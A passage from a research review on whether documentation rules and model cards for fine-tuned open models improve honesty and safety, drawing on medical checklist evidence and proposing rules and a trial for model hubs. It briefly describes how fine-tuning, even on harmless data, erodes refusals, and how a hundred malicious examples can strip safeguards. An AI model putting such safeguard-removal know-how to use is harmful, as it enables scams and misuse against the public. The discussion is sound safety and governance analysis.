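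Automatic tools are therefore most useful when they copy facts from files and leave visible gaps for the rest. For a fine-tuned model, those gaps would mostly concern the new data, the tests on the base and fine-tuned models, and any change in safety behaviour. The developer can fill them in with a few sentences on the day of training, when the training program is already open.

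## Does fuller documentation mean truer claims and better practice?

Fuller documentation does not reliably mean truer claims or better practice. A documentation rule could change what developers write, whether it is true, how they build and test their models, and which models other people choose. Most checklist studies measure only what authors write. Researchers who compared checklists or trial reports with another record often found that the two did not match. There is very little evidence on whether reporting rules change practice or readers' choices.

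### Checklists that do not match the paper

Authors often tick an item that they have only partly reported. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...?* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists alongside the papers. Six needed a special version of CONSORT, for example because they randomised whole groups of patients, but none of their authors had used it. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the paper on six important items. Only one paper matched its checklist on all six items, and the NPQIP group cites this result as "one case out of six".

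In one mismatch, the researchers had ticked the item on allocation concealment. Their paper explained that they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly for each participant. This does not tell a reader how they kept the assignment secret, though they may well have thought it was a full answer. With only six papers, the true share of checklists that match their papers could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%, so the study shows that mismatches happen but not how common they are.

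A much larger set of checklists comes from EMNLP, a conference on language technology that published the forms for all papers accepted to its two main tracks in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* The form asks general questions, such as whether the authors used or created any code, data or models, followed by detailed ones, such as whether they documented them. Answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a detailed one that follows from it is a contradiction. In the main track, 281 of the 1,809 checklists (15.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 6%) had at least one such contradiction, so at least one answer in each was presumably wrong.

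Authors who answer "no" to a detailed question have to explain why. Of 2,074 such explanations, 45% were blank or at most ten words long. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that length is a crude measure, since a short explanation can be good. Blank explanations are harder to excuse, and they were most common on the question about potential risks, where authors left about one in six blank.

False "yes" answers would do more harm, but nobody has checked for them systematically. Jinnath and Zhao did notice some authors citing their limitations section as proof that they had discussed risks, when the section covered only technical shortcomings. They also cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Good papers may have more to report, but the pattern still gives authors a reason to answer "yes" too readily.

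A web form could block contradictory answers automatically, but it could not detect a false "yes". Sometimes even the paper lacks the detail needed to check an answer. *'Invisible actors'*, a survey of 400 papers on cancer research in mice, found seven that claimed a formal sample size calculation. None of the seven described it fully enough for a reader to verify.

### Published trials against their own plans

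The best evidence on whether fuller documentation makes claims truer comes from *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), which compared trial reports with what the researchers had promised to measure. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's organisers listed all five journals as endorsers. For each trial, the team checked the published report for the outcomes that the researchers had specified before the trial began. The team took these outcomes from the protocol if it was public and otherwise from a registry.

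Undeclared changes matter because researchers who measure many things can report only the ones that turned out well. The trials had an average of 12 secondary outcomes. If a treatment does nothing and the 12 outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change in the paper, and the team counted declared changes as correct.

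By that standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. In Chauvin and colleagues' study of junior reviewers, experienced assessors also found a switched primary outcome in 36 of 119 manuscripts (30%).

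The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

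Some editors did not accept that the discrepancies were their responsibility. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was listed as an endorser. They added that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol and registry entry. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors thought the people who run a registry should deal with its errors. Editors at both journals also said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the papers they published included unplanned ones.

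The editors of *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date. The objection is fair, because 38 of the 67 trials had no public protocol from before the trial started, so the team had to rely on the registry. The count of discrepancies also depends on CONSORT's rule that each time point is a separate outcome, so a trial that measures depression at six visits has six chances for a discrepancy. And a missing secondary outcome does not make a trial's main conclusion wrong. However, the team published all its working and knew of only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

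COMPare covered only journals that endorse CONSORT, so it cannot show whether endorsement makes reports more accurate. It does show that a report in an endorsing journal with good editors and a strict-sounding policy can still contain undisclosed departures from the trial's plan.

The project was possible only because the researchers had put their plans on a dated public record. Fine-tuners have no equivalent, so someone could run five safety tests on a model and report only the best result without anyone knowing about the other four. But outsiders can test the model itself, which is a better check than any plan.

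### Reporting a precaution and taking it

Reporting rules might improve research by making people take precautions they would be embarrassed to admit skipping. A rise in reporting after a new rule cannot show that this happened, because researchers who already blinded their experiments may have just started to mention it. A paper can also satisfy a rule by reporting that nobody was blinded, as most papers that met the Nature checklist's blinding requirement did.

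What researchers do may differ widely from what they report. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* (Reichlin, Vogt and Würbel, 2016) surveyed everyone registered as running animal experiments in Switzerland, asking which precautions they normally took and which they had fully reported in their latest paper.

| Precaution | Normally take it | Reported it in latest paper |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 86% | 44% |
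| Sample size calculation | 69% | 18% |
| Blinded assessment of results | 47% | 27% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that a strict journal could raise the share of papers with a sample size calculation from 18% to 69% without changing anything in a laboratory.

However, these figures probably overstate how often researchers take these precautions. Only 302 of the 1,891 people invited completed the survey, and "normally" included those who answered that it depends. Earlier audits cited by Reichlin and colleagues found sample size calculations in an average of 0.5% of papers, compared with the 18% that respondents claimed. Many respondents also did badly at identifying which measures prevent a given bias, so some may have been taking precautions incorrectly without realising it. The true rate of blinding or randomisation probably lies between what papers report and what researchers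 claim.

This makes it risky to assume that researchers skipped the precautions they didn't report. *Reporting quality in preclinical animal experimental research in 2009 and 2018*, an audit of Danish studies, found modest increases in reported randomisation, blinding and sample size calculations. Its conclusions rest on the assumption that researchers who report few precautions also take few. Some surely do, but the Swiss survey suggests that others leave out precautions they took. The most common reason respondents gave for leaving them out was that reporting them was not necessary.

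Reichlin and colleagues found that people who knew the ARRIVE guidelines claimed to take more precautions. This would be expected if the guidelines were useful, but careful researchers may also be more likely to read guidelines. Journal endorsement did little to make researchers aware of ARRIVE. Of those whose latest paper was in a journal that endorsed it, 51% had never heard of it.

Medical trials offer a slightly better measure. Besides the "unclear" ratings described earlier, Cochrane reviewers rate a trial "high risk" when its report shows that the methods were inadequate, so this rating gives some evidence of how the trial was conducted. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* found that unclear ratings fell slightly over the periods after each version of CONSORT. Dechartres and colleagues also found signs that inadequate methods had become less common. But *Do acupuncture trials have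 lower risk of bias*, which covered 4,715 trials over five decades, found no significant change in the share rated high risk on any of the points examined.

Even high-risk ratings are hard to interpret over time. When authors report more, reviewers can move trials out of the unclear group, and some of those trials turn out to have been badly run. Fuller reporting can therefore make conduct look worse at first. To test whether reporting rules improve conduct, somebody would have to require a random half of laboratories to report on blinding before their experiments began, then check laboratory records to see what they did. The timing matters because a form submitted with the finished manuscript can only influence the next experiment.

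### A true statement that misleads

A true statement on a model card can still mislead readers. Safety is the clearest case. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that a safe base model may become less safe after training on harmless data, although people reasonably assume that it will stay safe.

They fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral, on two popular, harmless sets of general questions and answers, using versions with no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and question set five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Then they sent each resulting model 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test, and another language model judged whether each reply actually helped with the request.

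Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled in every combination. When the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was far smaller. This suggests that the damage comes mostly from the new content, not from the training process itself. A developer therefore cannot rule out this damage by pointing to a standard method or to clean data.

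The scores were also unstable. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the 440 requests, a difference of about 40, depending on the random seed used in training. Scores also shifted when the researchers repeated the test on identical weights, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. One model refused to write an attack on Asian students in one run and wrote it in another. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama versions more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

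These models were small, and the tests were all in English. In a smaller experiment, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave fewer harmful replies after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. People who fine-tune downloaded weights on their own computers do not get those safeguards.

So "we tested the model's safety" could be true of a developer who ran the test once, at the most favourable temperature, on a version saved halfway through training. For the claim to mean much, a card would have to give:

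- the name and version of the test, and which requests the developer used;
- the exact weights tested, including any compression;
- the temperature, the system prompt and any other settings that affect replies;
- who or what judged the replies;
- the number of repeats, with the lowest and highest scores;
- the base model's score under the same conditions.

The base model's score is the easiest to forget and perhaps the most useful. Suppose a card states that a fine-tuned model fulfilled 41% to 46% of harmful requests over five runs. Without the base model's score, a reader cannot tell whether fine-tuning caused this. It almost certainly did if the base model's range was 20% to 22%, but if that range was 39% to 47%, there is no sign of any change.

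Fraser and colleagues recommend training several versions with different seeds, but their advice is for researchers comparing methods. Someone who downloads a model gets one set of weights, so its developer only needs to repeat the test, not the training. Running 440 requests five times on both the fine-tuned model and its base produces 4,400 replies, which is a modest job for a small model.

Even a complete entry would cover only what the test measures. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless, so readers also need some measure of how it performs on ordinary tasks.

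### Checking cards against the models

There is little research on whether the claims in model cards are true. *Model Hubs and Beyond* comes closest to an audit. It re-tested 500 popular sentiment models and found that about 60% of their cards gave no performance score. Of the models with a score to compare, about 88% did worse in the new tests, and the paper concludes that the model authors had overstated performance.

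Almost none of the developers' cards named the data used for testing, so readers could not check most of the scores. For the audit, the researchers therefore used well-known datasets from similar subject areas. A model can score 90% on film reviews and 70% on financial news without either score being wrong, so the audit does not show that the cards misdescribed their models.

The same study found that card completeness correlated only weakly with better performance, with rank correlations mostly between 0.15 and 0.23. Complete cards can also be inaccurate. The cards that Toma and colleagues generated from a full template contained errors.

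The name of the base model seems more dependable. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that reading a modified model's card identified its base model almost as well as the best specialised method tested. But if the correct answers came from what uploaders had declared elsewhere on the site, this shows only that uploaders are consistent. Checking whether they are right would require comparing the models' weights.

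Nobody appears to have re-run the safety tests that developers describe in their cards. Doing so would be fairly easy if a card gave the details listed above, but impossible if it said only "safety tested".

### Do people who choose models read the cards?

No study seems to have recorded what people read as they chose a model. Indirect evidence suggests that many choose by popularity. Among the 1,207 sentiment models from which *Model Hubs and Beyond* drew its sample, the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. Popularity was a weak guide to quality, with correlations of at most 0.27 between a model's download rank and its performance before further training. People who had compared the models carefully would probably have chosen differently, though some may have cared more about speed or ease of use.

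Models with more complete cards tended to have more downloads in this sample (a correlation of 0.62), but the researchers point out that developers may take more trouble over a model once it becomes popular. The only direct test, the experiment with 42 new cards, gave conflicting results.

A card can be useful even if most users never open it. For COMPare, one team spent up to seven hours checking each trial and published the results, so readers did not have to check the trials themselves. A researcher, a company's security staff or a hub could do the same for a popular model, as long as its card contained claims precise enough for them to check.

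A better study would ask developers to choose between several models for a realistic task, and randomly vary whether the model cards included safety results for the base and fine-tuned versions. If including these safety results made no difference to the developers' choices, a documentation rule could not depend on users choosing safer models.

### Dishonest uploaders and unaware ones

A documentation rule will not stop someone who removes a model's safeguards in order to run scams. That person can leave the card blank, copy the base model's card or invent a test result. Removing the safeguards also takes little effort. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which a hundred malicious examples were enough, and others in which models that had refused every unsafe request refused only about 1% after training.

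The usual reply is that most people who fine-tune models mean well and do not know about the side effects. Fraser and colleagues think this is likely but did not measure it, and nobody seems to have surveyed fine-tuners about it. It is plausible because the side effect is surprising and the training software gives no warning.

Medical researchers make honest mistakes about reporting rules. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams whose trials they had criticised, and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. Some researchers thought it was enough to fix the outcomes before they saw the data, but CONSORT requires them to report any change made after the trial started. Others denied discrepancies in their own papers. Goldacre and colleagues do not accuse them of deliberate misrepresentation.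 These were experienced researchers publishing in leading journals, so hobbyists uploading a first model are unlikely to do better.

However, a developer can fill in a model card honestly and still be wrong. Someone who fine-tuned a model on cookery questions, for example, might sincerely but mistakenly write that it is as safe as its base model. A rule helps such a person only if it requires them to find something out, such as both models' scores on the same test, or to state that they ran no test. Many developers would tick a box marked "safety considered" in good faith, but readers would learn nothing about the models' safety from it.

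Some developers fall between these extremes. Some remove refusals deliberately and advertise the result as "uncensored", so they have no reason to hide it. Others are in a hurry and will tick whatever boxes get the model published, as some EMNLP authors seem to have done. The objection is right about deliberate abuse, which needs other defences, but it is a weak argument against documentation for everyone else. How much a rule would help depends on how many fine-tuners are unaware rather than careless, and there are no figures on that.

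## Who could enforce documentation of open models, and with what rule?

Model hubs such as Hugging Face are in the best position to enforce documentation, because uploaders need a hub to reach people, much as authors need a journal. Hubs have less leverage than journals, though, because a hobbyist whose upload fails a check can post the file on another site or decide not to share it. Hubs also receive too many models for staff to read every model card, and the language models that researchers have tested as checkers were bad at detecting missing information. The most workable rule would probably require a few facts that software can verify and reserve human checks for models that people download.

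### Who can refuse what

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub, points out that discussion usually centres on the original developers. The people who adapt models and the sites that host them get less attention. Several kinds of organisation could refuse an uploader something:

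| Who | What it can refuse | What it can see | How easily an uploader can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Publication, a place in search results, free hosting | Weights, card, version history and downloads, but not private data or tests | Fairly easily, at the cost of a smaller audience |
| Owner of the base model | Permission to use that model | Little after the download | Easily, by choosing a base model with looser terms |
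| Conference | Publication of a paper | The paper and whatever comes with it | Very easily for anyone without a paper |
| Funder or donor of computing time | Money or computing time | Mostly what recipients report | Easily for small projects |
| Commercial buyer | A contract | Whatever it demands before signing | Easily for anyone who gives models away |
| Regulator | Access to the market | Public files, and private ones on request | With difficulty for a known company, easily for an anonymous uploader |

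A hub can ask for documentation when the uploader wants something from it, as journals did with trial registration. It could accept a model that lacks the required facts but leave it out of search results. The uploader could still share a link with colleagues, but strangers would be unlikely to find the model. Chae and colleagues suggest similar measures, including badges and better visibility for well-governed models, and removal of repeatedly misused ones.

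A model hub may not want to enforce documentation rules. Unlike a journal, which can gain prestige by turning papers away, a hub grows by accepting uploads and risks losing them to a competitor.

The owner of a base model could require documentation in its licence. Chae and colleagues have redrafted the Apache 2.0 licence to do this, replacing the copyright notice with a model card, so people who pass the model on would presumably have to keep the card with it. They also identify weaknesses in relying on licences. Owners of open models usually cannot monitor what others do with the weights. Courts may decide that copyright does not cover weights, which would undermine a copyright licence. Fine-tuners who dislike the terms can choose another base model, since 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models have permissive licences.

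Conferences and funders have strong leverage over a small group of developers. A conference can refuse a paper until the model is documented, but most fine-tuned models have no paper. Funders can withhold money or computing time, but many people can fine-tune a model without their support. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as training the original model, and small jobs cost far less.

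A company that pays for a fine-tuned model can demand test results before it signs a contract, and it has a reason to read them. But most people download open models for free and never contact the uploader. A large company could still refuse to use undocumented models in its own products, which would matter to uploaders who want commercial users.

A regulator can fine a company or order a model off the market, but the EU's documentation duties cover very few fine-tuners, and the regulator may be unable to identify someone who uploads under a pseudonym. It would be easier to make a few large hubs apply the rule. In the EU that would probably need new law, because the AI Act treats the uploader, not the hub, as the provider.

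### Where the comparison with journals fails

Journal editors know who their authors are and can write to an author's university about a serious problem, but someone who uploads a model may be anonymous and can open a new account if the hub closes the old one.

Authors also need papers to get jobs and grants, so they will accept many demands from an editor. Most people who upload a model get no such reward, though they may hope for downloads. Wu and colleagues found that documentation separated popular models from unpopular ones more consistently than technical features did. This is only an association, and the experiment with 42 new cards did not settle whether a better card attracts users.

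Hubs also have no editors to ask for missing facts before a model appears. A published paper stays the same apart from corrections, but an uploader can replace a model's weights the day after passing a check, and the card will then describe the old model. Hubs keep a history of versions, so a rule could attach each card to one version and mark it as out of date when the weights change. Under Chae and colleagues' template, a card applies only to one release.

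Hubs have one advantage over journals in that they can remove a model from their search results at any time, whereas an editor has little left to withhold once a paper is published. A hub can therefore wait to see which models become popular before anyone checks their documentation.

With so many differences, the checklist trials cannot predict how much a hub's rule would achieve. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, argue that comparing medicine with AI is useful for generating a research strategy but not for making predictions. Their subject is how to establish that an AI system is reliable, but the same caution applies to documentation rules. A hub could use the evidence from medicine to choose which rules to test, but it would still have to test them.

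### What conferences learned from their checklists

The closest precedent in AI comes from research conferences. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, began requiring a checklist in 2019, and conferences on language technology followed in 2020. Under the NeurIPS instructions, reprinted in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), papers without a checklist "will be desk rejected", meaning rejected without review. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and add a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the final paper.

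Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed checklists from 10,405 submissions to four language technology conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared these with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, that Smith, Dodge and other colleagues had checked by hand for an earlier study. Researchers reported eight of the ten comparable items more often with the checklist. The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because the later figures come from researchers' claims about their own papers. After the initial rise, the answers hardly changed between conferences.

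Such claims can be wrong. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to have made their code available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked. Some authors may have meant that they would release the code later.

Others seem to have answered "yes" to everything just to get past the form. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with all "yes" answers were accepted less often than that trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of those answers were untrue and that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than the checklist.

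Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers so that authors would take more care. EMNLP did this in 2025, yet the forms still contained many contradictions and blank explanations. Jinnath and Zhao also found that more than half of authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work. *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors often fill out the checklist at the last moment, which may be part of the problem.

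A checklist also misses anything its questions don't cover. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) sets out 22 concerns about how researchers test AI models. The checklist EMNLP uses covers eight, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes a more basic complaint, that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". An author who invented the results could fill it in as easily as anyone else.

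A much smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, went further and checked the code. For each table or figure, authors listed the command that should reproduce it, the expected output and anything that outsiders could not reproduce. An AI agent then examined 133 results from 36 accepted papers, running the code where it could (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*).

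Of the 133 checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but 68 of those did not lead to a request to the authors. A result can be hard to reproduce for good reasons, such as private data or a very long running time. After human review, the organisers sent 20 requests about ten papers. They would not publish a paper with an unresolved request. All 20 requests were eventually closed, although some results remained unverified.

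The conference had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many problems the authors would have fixed anyway. But its result resembles that of the BMJ Open trial, in which authors also received specific requests from someone who could refuse publication. The conference's result also suggests that a hub should let uploaders explain a failed check before it penalises them.

### How much work would checking take?

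Hugging Face gained 1,145,805 models in 2025, according to Erfan and colleagues. If a trained person needs 15 minutes to check a card and works 1,750 hours a year, checking one card for each of those models would take about 164 people a full year.

| What staff would check | Models | Minutes each | Total hours | Full-time people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model added in 2025 | 1,145,805 | 15 | 286,000 | 164 |
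| Every model with over 100 downloads, once | 97,940 | 15 | 24,500 | 14 |
| The same 97,940 models at the BMJ Open pace | 97,940 | 87 | 142,000 | 81 |

The 15 minutes is an assumption. A card is much shorter than a trial report, so 87 minutes is probably too long, but even at that pace, checking only the models with over 100 downloads would take half as many people as checking every new model. Models with over 100 downloads made up 3.3% of the 2.9 million that Erfan and colleagues counted. After the first year, staff would have to check only models that newly passed 100 downloads and those whose weights had changed.

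These estimates cover reading the card, not checking whether it is accurate. If all 97,940 models were language models, running the 440-request safety test five times on each would produce about 215 million replies. A hub could instead test a random sample of models, as tax authorities do with returns.

### Could language models check the cards?

The evidence comes mostly from papers on medical trials. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 language models with trained methodologists at checking 150 trial reports against 37 CONSORT items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models, agreed with the methodologists on 80.6% of items, but a program that called every item adequate would have scored 70%.

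The models were much worse at finding gaps, which is the main purpose of a check. He and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of real gaps a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The highest F1 for inadequate items was 0.385, which a model would get by finding 38.5% of the gaps with 61.5% of its alarms false.

The models often marked an item as "not applicable" when the paper should have reported it. They also treated a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence that the researchers had concealed it. The instructions may have added to the errors, because the models had to read the whole paper and list only the problems, so any item a model overlooked counted as adequate.

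Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, asked about one item at a time and required the model to explain its reasoning. On 50 trials, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.89. An F1 score averaged over "reported" and "not reported" decisions can never be higher than accuracy, so the 0.89 probably describes only how well GPT-4 recognised information that was present. He and colleagues' best model did equally well at that, so GPT-4's apparently far better score probably doesn't show an improvement.

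In a separate check, people reviewed 2,210 decisions by a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. The model had trouble with items about events that may never have happened, such as a change to the trial's methods, and the researchers dropped four such items from their main analysis.

Different models can also score the same trials very differently. Tsybulnik and colleagues used three models to assess 20 trials for compliance with CONSORT, and the average scores were 80.8%, 64.4% and 54.7%. With a pass mark of 90%, five trials would have passed on ChatGPT-4o's scores and none on the other two models' scores. Nobody scored the trials by hand, so the study cannot show which model was most accurate. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, GPT-4o's scores for 20 surgical abstracts agreed moderately well with experts' scores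 (a concordance of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Authors may find even an imperfect checker useful. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM checker offered to NeurIPS authors, who volunteered 234 papers. More than 70% of survey respondents found it useful. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, followed by excessive strictness.

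The same assistant was easy to influence. Dong and colleagues report that its verdicts became more favourable when the explanations on the checklist were rewritten, although the papers had not changed. An uploader could influence a hub's checker in the same way by having another language model polish the model card.

Newer language models have overtaken all those tested here and may do much better. A hub could find out by having people score a few hundred model cards and comparing their scores with a newer model's. Until then, using a language model to send uploaders questions would be safer than using it to decide which models people can find. Ordinary software can already check simpler things, such as whether the named base model exists, whether a field contains only placeholder text, and whether the weights have changed since the uploader wrote the card.

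### Three proposals

The safety card by Chae and colleagues comes closest to what readers of a fine-tuned model's card would want. It has fields for the base model and version, any other models that supplied training text, and the new model's observed responses to harmful requests. People who fine-tune a model must update or replace the card. However, the form has well over a hundred fields, which is a lot to complete for someone who spent only a weekend training a model.

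Some of the boxes would also reveal very little. An uploader can tick "Safety properties compared to base model" without giving either model's score, and results on standard safety tests are optional. The researchers strongly recommend most sections but do not make publication depend on them.

Williams and colleagues start from the risks of modified models rather than documentation, and compare three broad approaches. Governments could regulate fine-tuners directly, make the original developers reduce the risks of later modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They recommend guidance for everyone, some duties for original developers, and targeted duties for fine-tuners only where those fine-tuners can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

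Voluntary guidance, like a journal's endorsement of CONSORT, is weak because ignoring it has no consequences. Duties on original developers suit cases where customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers, because the developer can limit what customers do there. These duties do less once anyone can download the weights.

Direct duties could work for the few fine-tuners they covered. Williams and colleagues discuss specific criteria, such as the amount of computation used, and general ones, such as whether the developer has reason to believe the modification creates an unacceptable risk. Specific criteria are easier to enforce but go out of date faster. With a general criterion, officials would have to argue with fine-tuners about what the fine-tuners had reason to believe, much as editors would have to argue about whether a registered outcome is too vague.

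STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of whether the most advanced models could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can use its questions to score a published report on whether it contains particular facts, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of test questions and the number of runs. The standard comes with examples of good answers and a three-page template.

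Most fine-tuners will never run a weapons test, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that their standard could be extended to other subjects fairly easily. Like CONSORT, it covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is. It is also voluntary, so a developer who ignores it faces at most a low score.

| Proposal | Are the requirements yes-or-no facts? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does something the uploader wants depend on it? | Penalties |
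|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety card (Chae and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, but not whether the answers are true | No, though badges might help | Delisting, but for misuse of the model |
| Voluntary guidance (Williams and colleagues) | Depends on the guidance | Often not | No | None |
| Duties on original developers (Williams and colleagues) | Depends on the duty | Partly | Not for the fine-tuner | Possible, but for the original developer |
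| Targeted duties on fine-tuners (Williams and colleagues) | Yes, if the criteria are specific | Only if reports are public | Possibly, access to the market | Possible |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Mostly | Yes, by scoring the report | No | A low score |

None of these proposals has every feature that seemed to matter in medicine, but a hub could combine parts of them. It could take the questions about origins from the safety card and the questions about testing from STREAM, and supply the missing precondition itself. Before a fine-tuned language model appeared in search results, the uploader would have to give:

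- the base model and its exact version;
- the source and approximate amount of the new training data;
- the results of a named safety test on both models, with the settings and number of runs, or the words "not tested".

Software could check that the answers are present and that the base model exists. Staff would read the card after the model passed 100 downloads. Since "not tested" would be an acceptable answer, nobody would have to invent a result to get a model listed.

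### The case against a rule

Documentation could take uploaders more time than it takes the hub. Writing a card took Liang and colleagues 40 minutes on average. At that rate, full cards for all the models added in 2025 would have taken about 764,000 hours, nearly three times as long as checking them, and most of those models will probably have few users. The three answers above should take much less time, particularly for someone who writes "not tested". A hub could also ask uploaders only to name the base model at first and require the rest when a model becomes popular, though by then the uploader may have forgotten the details or stopped working on the model.

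Readers might ignore the answers anyway. Chae and colleagues cite legal research that found compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that people who build on AI models are more expert than ordinary consumers. That is true of many companies, but hobbyists also download models.

If only one hub required documentation, some uploaders would move to another. The leading medical journals avoided this problem with trial registration because they acted together and authors had few equally good places to publish. Hugging Face's large audience would probably keep most uploaders there, but those who left might be the ones with the most to hide. Documentation on the site would then look better even if nobody had improved a model card.

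The strongest objection is that the rule might do little for safety. It would not stop anyone who removes safeguards on purpose, and Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Without better evidence, a burdensome rule would be difficult to justify on safety grounds. A rule that takes little effort to follow could still be worthwhile for people who need to know what they are downloading, and it might help careless fine-tuners notice unintended damage.

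### A trial on a model hub

A hub could test the rule before adopting it by randomly assigning uploaders of fine-tuned language models to three groups. The first group would see the usual upload page. The second would also see the three questions but could skip them, and the third would have to answer them before their model appeared in search results. Trained assessors who did not know which group each uploader was in would then judge whether each card reported safety adequately, counting a plain "not tested" separately.

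Suppose that 5% of cards currently report safety adequately and the hub wants to detect a rise to 10%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of models needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

This assumes that models are independent, but one person's cards tend to be similar. The hub should therefore randomise uploaders instead of models, so that nobody sees two versions of the page. It should also enlarge the groups by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of models per uploader and *r* is the correlation between cards by the same uploader. With five models per uploader and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so each group would need about 1,300 models from 260 uploaders.

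The number of models needed also depends on how many cards are adequate now. If 1% are and the rule doubled that to 2%, detecting the change would take about 2,300 models in each group, even before this adjustment.

Recruitment would be quick because Hugging Face gained about 3,100 models a day in 2025, though not all were fine-tuned language models. Scoring would take longer. If two assessors each spent 15 minutes per card on 3,900 cards, they would need 1,950 hours in total, a little more than one person's working year.

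The analysis should include people who saw the questions and gave up, because leaving them out would make the rule look better than it is. The hub could also search other sites for weights that uploaders had taken elsewhere, because identical files have identical digital fingerprints. Researchers should repeat the safety tests reported on a sample of cards to check whether they get similar scores.

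Because the weights are public, the researchers could also run the same safety test on every model in the trial, whatever its card contained. That would show whether requiring people to report a comparison with the base model leads them to publish safer models, an effect that the checklist trials in medicine could not measure.
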